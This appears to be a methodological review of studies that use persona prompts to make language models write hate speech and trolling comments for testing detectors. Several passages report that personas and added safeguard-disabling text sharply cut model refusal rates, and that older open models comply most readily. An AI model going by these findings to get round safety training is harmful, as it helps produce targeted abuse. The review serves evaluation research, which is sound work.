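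Researchers also have to find and remove refusals. A refusal left in the set can count as a harmful comment that the detector missed or, if judges label the text, as an unusually easy harmless one. Zhang and colleagues first searched for typical refusal phrases. They then used a second filter to find disclaimers, remarks about being a language model, and general discussions of prejudice in place of the persona's own words. This filter identified a further 8.6% of outputs, from 0.1% for Google's Gemini to 14.0% for Anthropic's Claude. The paper gives the same total of 791,283 valid texts before and after this step, so it is unclear which filters the total reflects. Searching for phrases can also remove harmful comments by mistake, because many bigoted remarks begin with "I'm sorry, but".

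Kazemi and colleagues repeated each refused request until they had the number of conversations they wanted. This hides how often each model refused, and the finished set still contains only conversations that a model was willing to write.

Personas appear to make refusals less common. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of direct requests but 29.5% of persona prompts. The drop was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 100% to 79.9%) and Claude 3 Haiku (from 100% to 87.7%).

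The personas may not explain the whole drop in refusals, for two reasons. First, the persona prompts also present the task differently from the direct requests, and the comparison doesn't separate the two changes. Second, all three persona figures match the refusal rates in the full run to the decimal, although the paper describes the comparison as a smaller experiment with 3,400 prompts per condition. Half the prompts in the full run asked for positive views. If the persona figures come from the full run, and the direct requests asked only for negative views, some of the drop is due to easier requests. A fair test would keep the task and the wording the same and remove only the persona.

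### The choice of generators

In the full run, the share of prompts that produced a usable answer ranged from 12.3% to 99.2%. The table shows how this affected the make-up of Zhang's data. The last column gives each model's marginal coverage, explained below.

| Generator | Access | Prompts answered | Share of valid texts | Marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 99.2% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
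| Gemma 2 9B | open | 89.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | open | 78.9% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | open | 71.4% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | commercial | 70.5% | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | open | 67.1% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | commercial | 20.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | commercial | 12.3% | 2.4% | 5.8% |

A model can have a high answer rate and still write little hate, since answering only the positive prompts would give it a rate of 50%. The three commercial models wrote 20% of the valid texts but, by the paper's rates, only about 5% of those that the judges considered hateful. Nearly all the hate in the data therefore comes from the other five models, which are small and open.

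Zhang and colleagues used several generators so that the data would not depend on one model's style or tendency to refuse. To check that each model added to the coverage, they turned the texts into embeddings and chose a set of reference points spread over them. Each point counts towards the model that wrote the nearest text, and a model's marginal coverage is its share of the points. Claude wrote 2.4% of the texts but accounts for 5.8% of the points, so it evidently writes in ways that the others don't. Qwen's share of the points is smaller than its share of the texts. Leaving out any one model changed the fill distance, which measures the largest gap in coverage, by 3% to 8%.

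This is decent evidence that mixing models broadens the data. However, the measure covers all the valid texts, most of which are harmless, so the variety Claude adds may be mainly in how the polite texts are worded.

Newer models may produce even less hate speech. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study by Shen and colleagues with three newer models added. They sent 1,836 requests to each of nine models, and two thirds of the requests included text designed to switch off the model's safeguards. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two of OpenAI's more recent models, produced no hate speech. Another OpenAI model labelled the outputs, but a manual check of 100 outputs from each generator found no labelling errors for these two.

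GPT-5-nano gave 315 answers that were not refusals, and GPT-OSS gave 316. Half of Becker's requests were positive or neutral, and 306 of these came without the added text. Both totals are close to 306, so the models probably answered the harmless requests that came without the added text and refused nearly everything else, including the harmless requests that came with it.

Most of the hate in Becker's set came from Mistral 7B, with 1,253 texts, and from four older open models, with between 742 and 874 each. Mistral, the one recent exception to the decline, is also a small open model. Zhang's data is similar. Six of its eight generators date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest single source is Llama 3.1, which refused almost nothing. Researchers who want a lot of hateful text mostly end up using older or more permissive models, because those models will produce it.

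How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to flood a forum with machine-written abuse will also pick a model that complies, and open models remain available after their makers have released safer ones, so permissive generators are the right choice for testing against that threat. The generator's skill matters more if the synthetic text is meant to represent what people write. A small model may handle irony or coded language clumsily, and a detector that catches its text may not catch a clever human troll. Becker's study did not use the newest models, so its result doesn't settle whether personas would make more difference with them.

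The same trend makes the studies harder to repeat. GPT-4 produced 312 hateful texts for Shen and colleagues, but the version that Becker and colleagues used produced none. GPT-3.5's total fell from 1,079 to 455, while its refusals rose from 355 to 1,043. The two teams labelled the texts differently, but that is unlikely to explain roughly 700 more refusals. Generating tests is attractive partly because anyone can make a new set when the old one becomes outdated. With a commercial model, however, the same prompts may no longer work a year later, whereas a saved copy of an open model will behave as it did before.

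### Misuse and release

People could use the same methods to generate text for real abuse, and the methods are cheap. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 on fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor to generate their whole corpus, and no generator needed more than a day. They argue that their work doesn't create the ability to generate hate, because the underlying models were already public, but they concede that packaging the steps into one system may add some risk. Lee and colleagues worry about propaganda and disinformation, because people are bad at telling machine-written text from human writing.

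The teams take different precautions. An ethics board approved Lee and colleagues' evaluation, in which five people judged whether comments were harmful. The participants knew that they might see toxic material and could withdraw at any time. These measures protect the people who read the text but do little to control how it is used later, and the dataset is openly available on GitHub.

Zhang and colleagues release their code, the selected personas and a representative sample of the training set, under terms that limit their use to research. They say they will not offer an unrestricted tool for generating hate and will edit the published prompts where necessary. Kumar and colleagues also rely on terms of use, and they call for regular ethical reviews and human oversight. Such terms give honest researchers clear guidance but are unlikely to stop anyone who intends to cause harm. Becker and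 colleagues go further by requiring people to request access to their data and code.

There is also an ethical reason to use synthetic text. Collecting real cyberbullying means handling children's private conversations, and Kazemi and colleagues point out that reading them can distress annotators and may traumatise victims again. An invented chat has no real victim, and when a model labels it, fewer people have to read it.

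A few thousand more rude comments probably make little difference to a troll, who can already find plenty online. Comments that popular detectors are known to miss are more useful to someone trying to avoid moderation, and a successful stress test produces these. Controlling access therefore makes more sense for the missed comments than for the rest of a dataset. It would also help keep them out of future models' training data. Once a generated test set is freely available online, it can leak into that data like any other static benchmark.

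## Checking that the text is harmful

A model asked for a harmful comment may refuse, or write something so mild that hardly anyone would object. If such texts stay in the test set labelled as harmful, a detector's score drops when it correctly lets them through. For example, if a tenth of the texts labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 90% of harmful texts, while a detector that flags everything would appear to catch them all.

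Hartvigsen's team labeled most of ToxiGen's texts according to the prompts used to generate them. Researchers using personas have mostly had judges read the texts instead. Judges called nearly all of the comments in Lee and colleagues' study harmful, but only about one in seven of the texts in Zhang and colleagues' study hateful. These results are compatible, largely because the two teams asked for different things and used different definitions to judge them.

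### The definition given to the judges

Lee and colleagues showed each judge the whole thread and the new comment, and asked whether the comment was harmful. They defined harm as anything that directly or indirectly undermines people's safety, dignity, or ability to join an online discussion in good faith. This includes threats, hate speech, misleading other participants, and persistently changing the subject. The definition suits the generator's instructions because the trolling strategies include digression and provocation.

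Zhang and colleagues showed the judges only the text and asked whether it was hate speech. Their prompt defines hate speech as content that expresses hatred or promotes violence against people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. This definition is narrower than the United Nations definition they cite elsewhere, which also includes pejorative and discriminatory language. If a persona calmly says that deaf people shouldn't be managers, the remark is discriminatory, but a judge who reads the prompt literally could say that it expresses no hatred.

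Becker and colleagues gave their judge the full UN definition, with twelve examples and a warning that swearing is not necessarily hate speech. One of the harmless examples praises Native American cultures in extremely foul language. Their judge could also answer "not applicable" when the generator had refused, which the other two teams' judges could not do.

Changing the definition of hate speech can change many of a dataset's labels. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabelled tweets from English, French and Greek datasets using the project's own definition. Their labels generally agreed poorly with the original ones. The Greek dataset had more positive labels because its makers were looking for offensive language, while the English and French datasets seemed to use narrower definitions. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, with at least one saying yes and another saying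 no for 29% of the English tweets, 22% of the Greek and 10% of the French.

### Success rates with and without personas

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The table gives the share of trolling comments classified as harmful, averaged over the two judges.

| Generator | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88.7% | 95.8% |
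| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 97.2% |

The paper reports an overall rise from 90.4% to 96.8%, but its figures with personas average 97.4%, so the gain is about 7 points rather than 6.4. The differences between generators matter more than this error. GPT-4o gained 14 points and the DeepSeek model 7, while Llama, which had almost no room to improve, fell slightly.

Refusals may explain part of the gain, because a refusal left in the data is not a harmful comment. This is plausible for GPT-4o, which refused every request for abusive text when the prompt did not state a research purpose. It is less plausible for the DeepSeek model, which refused such requests least often of the three models.

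The strategy instructions could also explain the higher success rate, because they told the generator how to be harmful and gave examples. Lee's team published success rates only for prompts with both halves of the persona and for prompts with neither. The whole gain could therefore come from the strategy, and none from describing the user as, for example, a toy collector or a yacht captain.

The model judges also needed a control, because a judge that answered "yes" to every comment would give a success rate of 100%. Lee's judges weren't doing that, since they rejected about 17% of the comments GPT-4o wrote without personas. But Lee and colleagues do not report how often the judges called ordinary Reddit comments harmful. Under such a broad definition, many sarcastic or off-topic comments by real users might also count. Running the judges on a few hundred real comments from the same threads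 would have been an easy way to check.

The two judges also seem to have assessed different numbers of comments. Claude's rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that it judged about 200 comments from each set. GPT-4o's rates are consistent with judging the full 3,000. A rate of 94% on 200 comments has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

### Five readers and a hundred comments

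Lee and colleagues included harmless comments in their human study. They recruited five people aged 25 to 34 through university notice boards, all fluent in English and used to online discussions. The participants read 100 comments, each shown in its thread. Half were trolling comments, and the rest came from personas instructed to be helpful and non-toxic.

On average, a reader's verdict matched the generator's instruction for 88.8% of the comments, and the majority verdict matched it for 96%. The readers also agreed well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance:

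κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual proportion of "yes" answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' version handles more than two. If the readers called about half of these comments harmful, chance agreement would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.70 would mean that two readers agreed on about 85% of the comments, since (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

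This is good evidence that GPT-4o's trolling comments mostly read as harmful, but the study is small. The majority got four comments wrong, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether they were trolling or helpful. If all four were trolling, then 46 of the 50 trolling comments (92%) read as harmful, with a margin of error from about 81% to 97%. If all four were helpful, the figure is 100%.

The task was also fairly easy, since the readers had to distinguish deliberate trolling from deliberate helpfulness. Real threads contain many comments in between, such as blunt replies and bad jokes, and readers are likely to disagree about these. GPT-4o wrote all 100 comments, so the study provides little evidence about the other two generators.

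Lee and colleagues also do not report that either models or people checked whether the comments based on categories of abuse were harmful. This gap is significant because refusals were much more common in that setting, so some of the supposedly abusive comments that detectors missed may not have been abusive.

### Six judges and a voting rule

Zhang and colleagues needed labels for 791,283 texts, far more than people could read. As judges, they used four general language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B) and two detectors (OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3). A text counts as hate if at least four of the six judges label it that way.

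They chose the number of votes by testing the judges on 14,385 human-labelled posts from HateXplain, after removing posts labelled offensive but not hateful. The last column below follows from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates.

| Votes needed | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8% | 95.9% | 79.4% | 35% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 91.8% | 82.1% | 24% |
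| 5 | 81.8% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 13% |
| 6 | 85.2% | 30.7% | 45.1% | 4% |

Four votes gave the best F1, 82.1%, but the best single judges, Claude and Gemini, each reached 81.8%. The main benefit of voting is probably that the labels don't depend on a single company's model.

HateXplain is also a poor guide to the generated text. The published figures imply that about 43% of the calibration posts were hateful and that the four-vote rule wrongly flagged about a quarter of the rest. The same rule flagged only 13.9% of the generated texts, so it must make far fewer false positives there. HateXplain's harmless posts come from Twitter and Gab, and many may contain slurs or angry political talk, whereas much of the generated text is polite monologue. If the judges behave differently on the two kinds of text, the best number of votes may differ too. Four was a reasonable choice, but it needed testing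 on a labelled sample of the generated text.

Zhang's team labelled a text harmless if fewer than four judges voted that it was hateful. About 75% of the texts received no votes or one. Another 87,602 texts, or 11%, received two or three. The team calls these ambiguous but still labelled them harmless, so a text can have that label even if half the judges considered it hateful.

### Why one rate is 97% and the other 14%

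The most obvious difference is that half of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asked for positive views, but this can't explain the whole gap. The eight generators received 621,520 positive prompts and gave 791,283 valid answers in total. Even if they answered every positive prompt, at least 169,763 answers must have come from negative ones. The judges labelled 109,788 texts as hate, so at most 65% of the answers to negative prompts were hateful. If the answers were split evenly between positive and negative prompts, the figure would be no more than 28%. The actual maximum is probably between 28% and 65%, since models tend to refuse negative prompts more often.

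A large gap therefore remains, and much of it probably comes from differences in the task and the definition. Zhang asks the model for a character's "private, unfiltered" negative views about a group, so the model can answer with a complaint or mild condescension. Lee and colleagues ask directly for a harmful comment and explain how to write one. Nearly half of Zhang's personas also come from a general collection and aren't particularly hostile to anyone.

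The definitions of harm also widen the gap. A comment that misleads people about the thread's topic counts as harmful for Lee's judges but not for Zhang's, because it doesn't target an identity group. Nobody has judged the same texts under both definitions, so we can't say how much of the gap is due to the definitions alone. Doing this would be easy and would also help explain detection rates, since detectors built to find hate catch a smaller share of harmful texts when harm is defined broadly.

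Zhang's hate rates for GPT-4o-mini conflict. The rate for all its text is 3.6%, but the rates for the two sources of personas are 21.3% and 6.8%, which imply about 15% overall given the number of personas from each source. The 3.6% is probably right for the finished corpus, because the counts implied by the eight generators' separate rates add up almost exactly to the total of 109,788.

The higher rates may cover only the answers to negative prompts. This would narrow the gap but probably not close it, since the published counts imply a hate rate of at most 12% among GPT-4o-mini's answers to those prompts. The higher rates may instead come from an earlier set of judges. The paper's section on costs mentions a "three-judge voting procedure", although six judges produced the labels.

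### Agreement with people

Zhang and colleagues also had three human annotators check each of 400 texts. They chose the texts to cover every level of agreement among the six judges, so borderline cases are more common in this sample than in the corpus. The judges' label matched the human majority for 87.0% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.727. The average kappa between two human annotators was only 0.411.

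The first kappa compares the vote of six judges with the vote of three people, and voting evens out individual quirks. The second compares single annotators, so the difference between the two kappas doesn't show that the judges are more reliable than people. A fairer comparison would be between the six judges' label and each annotator's separately, or between one group of three people and another.

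The human figure of 0.411 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. All three annotators agreed on 281 of the 400 texts, so two annotators agreed about 80% of the time on average. About 61% of the labels in this comparison were "hate", so chance agreement would be about 0.52 and kappa about 0.58. The published figure may be an average over different groups of annotators, but the paper doesn't explain it. At 0.58, two individuals still agree less than the two majorities do, but the gap is smaller than in the published figures.

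The judges' label matched the human one for 276 of the 281 texts on which the annotators were unanimous, or 98.2%. Across all 400 texts, it matched for 348, or 87.0%, so the judges agreed with the majority on only 72 of the 119 texts that divided the annotators. That is 61%, not much better than a coin toss. The six judges seem to be little help with disputed texts, though they label clear ones very well.

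Even a small error rate also produces many mislabelled texts in a corpus this size. When none of the six judges voted for hate, the human majority agreed 96% of the time. If the other 4% are hateful, and the same rate holds for all 593,893 texts with zero or one vote for hate, the corpus contains about 24,000 hateful texts labelled harmless. Subtler kinds of hate are probably over-represented among these texts because they are the easiest to overlook.

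### Errors in one direction

Becker and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-5-mini, but tested it more thoroughly. They ran it on the 7,838 texts that Shen's team had labelled by hand, and 86.4% of its labels matched the human ones. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73, similar to that of Zhang's six judges, although the two samples are not equally difficult.

GPT-5-mini labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. It labelled 52% of the set as hate, while people labelled 46%. A separate check of 900 newly generated texts also found 58 harmless texts labelled as hateful and 19 hateful texts labelled as harmless. A judge that errs in this direction makes a generator look more successful than it is and penalises a detector for correctly passing harmless text.

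Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the text and which group it was about. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from people's on 6.2% of the texts by GPT-3.5 but on 28.9% of those by OPT, an older model from Meta that often produces fragments. Its F1 was above 0.95 for text about Christians and Mormons but about 0.76 for text about Asian and Black people. This gap makes it risky to compare hate rates between groups. In Zhang and colleagues' corpus, the rate runs from 3.5% for atheists to 27.0% for Jews. Much of that difference may be real, but some of it could come from judges that more readily label text about certain groups as hateful.

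Sometimes two judges differ mainly in how much it takes for them to call something hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate this from the hatefulness of the text. They had nine recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate comments from Measuring Hate Speech. Human annotators had already answered the same ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The statistical model is

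log (p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side is the log odds that a rater picks answer k rather than the next milder answer. It rises with θ_n, the hatefulness of comment n. It falls with δ_i, which is higher for questions about more extreme content, and with α_j, the reluctance of rater j to give severe ratings. The last term, τ_k, is the extra step needed to reach answer k. Suppose one rater is equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree" for some comment. When choosing between those two answers for the same comment, a rater whose α is higher by 1 would choose "strongly agree" only 27% of the time.

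The nine models ranked the comments by hatefulness in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.916). But they differed systematically from people in how readily they made specific judgements, and were much more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised its target or called for violence. Among a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant (a correlation of 0.52). A team that replaces an old judge with a newer one could therefore see its success rate fall without any change in the generated text.

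A judge can rank every text correctly by harmfulness and still report the wrong rate of harmful text if its threshold is too high or too low. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) raises a similar problem in research on replies to hate speech. A model judge correlated strongly with people, but the correlation was for rankings of whole systems, not verdicts on individual replies. The paper recommends checking a judge against people again for each new model, prompt and task. For persona-based tests, this would mean a fresh human sample for each generator and each definition of harm. None of the three teams fully did this.

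Adding more model judges doesn't remove an error that they share. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models agreed closely on the question about violence, with a score of 0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Yet the models also misused the answer scale in similar ways. A comment should have to be more violent to get "strongly agree" than to get "agree", but for this question the steps on the scale came out in no consistent order.

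### Models that judge their own text

In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the user profiles and a third of the comments, then judged all the comments. There was little sign that it too readily labelled its own comments harmful, as a model might if they matched its own idea of harm. GPT-4o called 95.8% of its own persona comments harmful, slightly fewer than the 98.5% that Claude, an outside judge, called harmful.

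Zhang and colleagues' judges and generators overlap more, since four of the six judges also generated text. Each judge has only one vote, so it could change the verdict on its own text only when the vote is close. The judges found very little hate in the text from three of these four models, but Gemma's rate was 15.3%, in line with generators that weren't judges. The commercial models' low rates more likely come from safety training than from judges being lenient on their own text.

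A bigger problem is that two of the judges, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3, are themselves detectors. A text needs four votes out of six to count as hate, so the judges must, on average, have flagged at least two thirds of the texts labelled hate. A detector that helped to label the set therefore has an advantage over one that did not. Zhang and colleagues largely avoid this by using other benchmarks to compare the two with their own detectors. A smaller overlap remains because one of those benchmarks is HateXplain, which they also used to choose the voting rule.

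The voting rule can also mislabel subtle hateful texts in a set meant for stress-testing. If most of the judges miss the hate in a text, it goes into the set as harmless, and when a detector catches it, that correct answer counts as a false positive. The hardest cases are therefore the most likely to have the wrong label, and the test can't reveal a weakness that a detector shares with most of the judges. To find what detectors miss, it would be better to have people read the texts that got two or three votes for "harmful" than to count them all as harmless.

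Circularity may have affected Becker and colleagues' results. On the texts that people had labelled, OpenAI's current moderation model had an F1 of 0.838, slightly behind a classifier called TweetHate at 0.844. On the new texts, which GPT-5-mini had labelled, OpenAI's model rose to 0.891 and TweetHate fell to 0.824. Becker and colleagues say that OpenAI's model probably led because OpenAI models did both the labelling and the detection. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the texts had also changed, which could explain the lead too. Becker and colleagues could have separated the two effects by scoring the detectors on the old texts with GPT-5-mini's labels, which they already had.

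### When readers disagree

All these checks produce a single label, although people often disagree about hate speech for good reasons. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), six annotators rated 469 tweets related to the European refugee crisis, and their agreement was very low. According to the paper, a person's cultural background and sensibilities affect what they count as hate.

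Model judges tend to agree with each other more than people do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that replacing people with models in contested tasks such as judging harm may hide useful disagreement. If a third of readers find a comment hateful, "harmless" is a poor description of it, and a moderator would probably want to know that some readers found it hateful.

Some researchers have tried to recover the disagreement by giving the judges personas, which does make the verdicts more varied. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four open models personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types. The verdicts differed from persona to persona and sometimes contradicted the correct labels. However, this variation is only useful if it resembles the variation among people's verdicts.

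In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2025) had two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, label 571 posts as each of 1,000 personas from PersonaHub. The labels varied much more than when the models repeated the task 1,000 times without personas. A persona that agreed well with the human labels usually did so again on later runs. However, Mistral's labels generally matched the human majority less well with a persona than without one.

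The researchers then added only the word "black" or "conservative" to neutral personas. Earlier work had found that Black annotators rate anti-Black posts as more toxic than white annotators do, and that conservative annotators are less likely to call such posts toxic. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen's average rating for anti-Black posts was 4.69 as the Black personas and 4.61 as the conservative ones, a tiny difference in the direction expected from the earlier work. Mistral's averages were 4.51 and 4.58, which is the opposite direction. Only Qwen's shifts on the anti-Black posts were statistically significant.

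The results for a few individual posts were more encouraging. In both models, the conservative personas rated some friendly, reclaimed uses of a racial slur as more toxic than the Black personas did. This fits the earlier work, in which more conservative annotators tended to rate posts containing the slur as more racist. Fröhling and colleagues take the results as evidence that personas can reproduce human differences in a controllable way. That seems too optimistic given that the shifts were less than a tenth of a point, although the larger models now available might do better.

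*Hate Personified* (2024) is more cautious. It found that models were more sensitive to some demographic groups than others, and advised against relying on them uncritically as a substitute for annotators from those groups. For now, judges with personas could help find texts that people are likely to disagree about, but researchers still have to ask members of the targeted group whether they find those texts hateful.

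## Measuring how varied the text is

Lee's and Zhang's teams both used personas mainly to make the generated text more varied, and both report that it worked. They support this by measuring repeated wording, the mix of harm types, and the distance between the texts' embeddings. These measures sometimes give conflicting results for the same texts, and several depend on the length or number of texts.

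### Repeated words and phrases

Self-BLEU measures how much wording the texts in a set share. It builds on BLEU, a score for comparing a machine translation with a reference translation. BLEU usually calculates the fraction of a text's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four fractions.

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set repeat each other's wording, so a lower value means more variety. For example, of two invented comments, "Fans like you ruin every forum" and "Fans like you ruin this game", the first shares 4 of its 6 words with the second, along with 3 of its 5 pairs of consecutive words, 2 of its 4 triples and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.51, or 51 on a scale of 100. Self-BLEU averages such scores over the whole set. It only reflects exact wording, so "Your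 sort spoils all our boards" would score 0 against either comment, even though it is much the same insult.

Self-BLEU values from different papers are hard to compare. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines it by comparing each text with all the others at once, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes comparing texts in pairs. The first method gives higher values because a phrase is much more likely to appear somewhere in 2,999 other comments than in any one of them. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) also reports a fault in the official code, which compared a set with itself only the first time it ran.

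The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because each further word is less likely to be new, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains. A 20-word comment might contain 18 different words, for a ratio of 0.90, but a thousand such comments together won't contain 18,000 different words. Vocabulary size, the count of different words, instead rises with length.

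The table shows Lee and colleagues' results for trolling comments. The last column is the vocabulary size divided by the type-token ratio, and is not in the paper.

| Generator | Persona | Self-BLEU | Type-token ratio | Vocabulary | Total words (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 3.877 | 0.039 | 4,044 | 104,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 1.699 | 0.051 | 6,776 | 133,000 |
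| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | no | 1.750 | 0.065 | 4,394 | 68,000 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | yes | 1.208 | 0.076 | 6,890 | 91,000 |
| GPT-4o | no | 2.259 | 0.078 | 4,707 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 1.522 | 0.066 | 6,902 | 105,000 |

Self-BLEU fell for all three generators when personas were added. Longer comments probably don't explain the drop, since *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found little correlation between Self-BLEU and length in a study of news summaries. But the comments shared little wording even without personas, presumably because they answer different threads. GPT-4o's score fell from 2.3 to 1.5, apparently on a scale of 100.

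GPT-4o's type-token ratio got worse, probably because its average comment grew from about 20 words to 35. Its vocabulary grew by 47%, but this is equally hard to interpret because its total text grew by 73%. The results for the other two generators are more convincing. Llama's vocabulary grew by 68% while its text grew by 28%, and the DeepSeek model's vocabulary grew by 57% while its text grew by 34%. Vocabulary normally grows more slowly than text, so length can't explain these gains.

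*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends always reporting text length, and suggests cutting all the sets to the same length as a crude way to make them comparable. Lee's comments based on categories of abuse happen to be nearly the same length with and without personas, so they come close to this comparison. Llama wrote about 86,000 words without personas and 87,000 with them, and its vocabulary rose from 2,057 to 3,406. The DeepSeek model wrote slightly less with personas, yet its vocabulary rose from 2,113 to 3,147. These increases are the best evidence in Lee's paper that personas make the wording richer.

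The abuse itself may not have become more varied. In the abuse setting, the DeepSeek model used a larger vocabulary but repeated phrases about as much as before (Self-BLEU went from 2.467 to 2.406). A model could produce this pattern by putting nouns from the user's hobbies into the same few insults.

Lee and colleagues also tested threads in other languages and found a change in the same direction. Llama's Self-BLEU fell from 62.03 to 44.59. However, if the published vocabulary sizes and ratios covered all 3,000 comments that each model wrote, the comments would average only one to three words, so the figures probably cover a small part of them.

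### The mix of harm types

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set is spread over categories. If *p_i* is the share of texts in category *i*, the entropy in bits is

H = − Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

If the texts are split evenly among four categories, each category contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If 85% of the texts are in one category and 5% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.85 × 0.234 + 3 × 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.85 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.8 in the second.

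Lee and colleagues defined ten types of trolling after studying the rules of Reddit forums. The types include posting spoilers, giving harmful advice, belittling people and nitpicking, with a "miscellaneous" type for the rest. GPT-4o then sorted the comments into these types. For the comments GPT-4o had written itself, the entropy of the types rose from 2.485 without personas to 2.766 with them, equivalent to a rise from 5.6 to 6.8 equally common types. The maximum entropy for ten types is 3.32. Llama's entropy rose the most, from 2.251 to 2.699, and the DeepSeek model's rose the least, from 2.596 to 2.765.

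Part of this gain follows from the design, because the persona prompts assign one of six strategies at random. If each strategy always led to its own type of trolling, the entropy would be about log₂ 6, or 2.58, even if the user profiles had no effect. Lee's team chose the ten types independently of the strategies, but some closely match a strategy. For example, the strategy "antipathy" means subtly introducing a provocative subject, and one of the types is inserting controversial topics. Publishing the entropy for prompts with only a profile would have shown whether the invented users increase the variety.

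Entropy also doesn't measure variety within a type. A dataset containing just ten insults, one of each type, with each repeated 300 times, would reach the maximum entropy of 3.32.

### How refusals distort the scores

Because of refusals, the abuse comments that GPT-4o wrote without a persona contain only 152 distinct words. This set still has by far the highest type-token ratio of the English sets, 0.367 compared with 0.056 for the comments with personas, but only because it is so short.

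Its other scores are the worst of any English set in the study, with a Self-BLEU of 6.201 and an entropy of 0.267 bits. A set of 22 comments, 21 of one type and one of another, would have that entropy. This is consistent with the earlier estimate, based on the word count, that the set contains about twenty comments instead of the planned 3,000.

Lee and colleagues could have compared variety fairly by repeatedly drawing 22 random comments from the persona set and measuring the variety of each sample.

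### Distances between embeddings

Embedding-based measures can detect when two differently worded comments mean the same thing. The simplest is the mean pairwise cosine distance, which is the cosine distance between two texts' embeddings, averaged over all pairs.

A set of comments can have a high mean distance and still be very repetitive. Suppose 3,000 comments consist of ten unrelated sentences, each copied 300 times, with a distance of 1 between any two different sentences. About 90% of the pairs then contain two different sentences, so the mean distance is about 0.90. Lee's 3,000 comments have a mean distance of 0.920, which is about what a dozen sentences copied in this way would give. Lee's comments are certainly not that repetitive, but you couldn't tell that from the mean distance alone.

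Fill distance, which Zhang and colleagues also used to check their choice of personas, measures gaps in coverage instead. Here it is the largest distance from any text in a reference collection to its nearest generated text, so one unusual reference text can determine the result. Larger generated sets also have an advantage, because adding a text to them can never increase the fill distance.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about all 34 identity groups with and without personas. With personas, the mean distance rose from 0.42 to 0.58, and the fill distance fell from 0.81 to 0.67. These are large changes, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the prompt without a persona apparently varies only in the group it names, so the model receives the same 34 requests repeatedly, and any change of wording might have added some variety. Second, refusals may have left far fewer texts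 in the direct set. At the refusal rates in the team's earlier test, GPT-4o-mini would answer about 130 of 3,400 direct requests, compared with about 2,400 for the persona prompts. The paper doesn't give the number of texts in the comparison of variety. If the sets were that uneven, the persona set's larger size would have helped lower its fill distance, and a few refusals missed by the filter could have lowered the mean distance of the direct set, since refusals resemble each other.

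Zhang and colleagues also checked whether more dissimilar personas produce more dissimilar text. They ranked pairs of personas by the distance between their descriptions and by the distance between their outputs, averaged over identity groups. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.61. This supports choosing dissimilar personas, though averaging over the groups removes much of the noise and makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single texts. The correlation could also come partly from monologues repeating words from their personas' descriptions, which would make the monologues differ even when the prejudice is the same.

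Variety also differed between the two sources of personas. Text from the general PersonaHub personas had a mean distance of 0.62 and 3,412 different words per thousand texts, compared with 0.51 and 2,847 for the personas inferred from 4chan posts, whose texts were also shorter. The 4chan-based personas produced hate more often but their text was less varied, which is a problem for a team that needs many varied examples of hate.

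### Comparison with text written without personas

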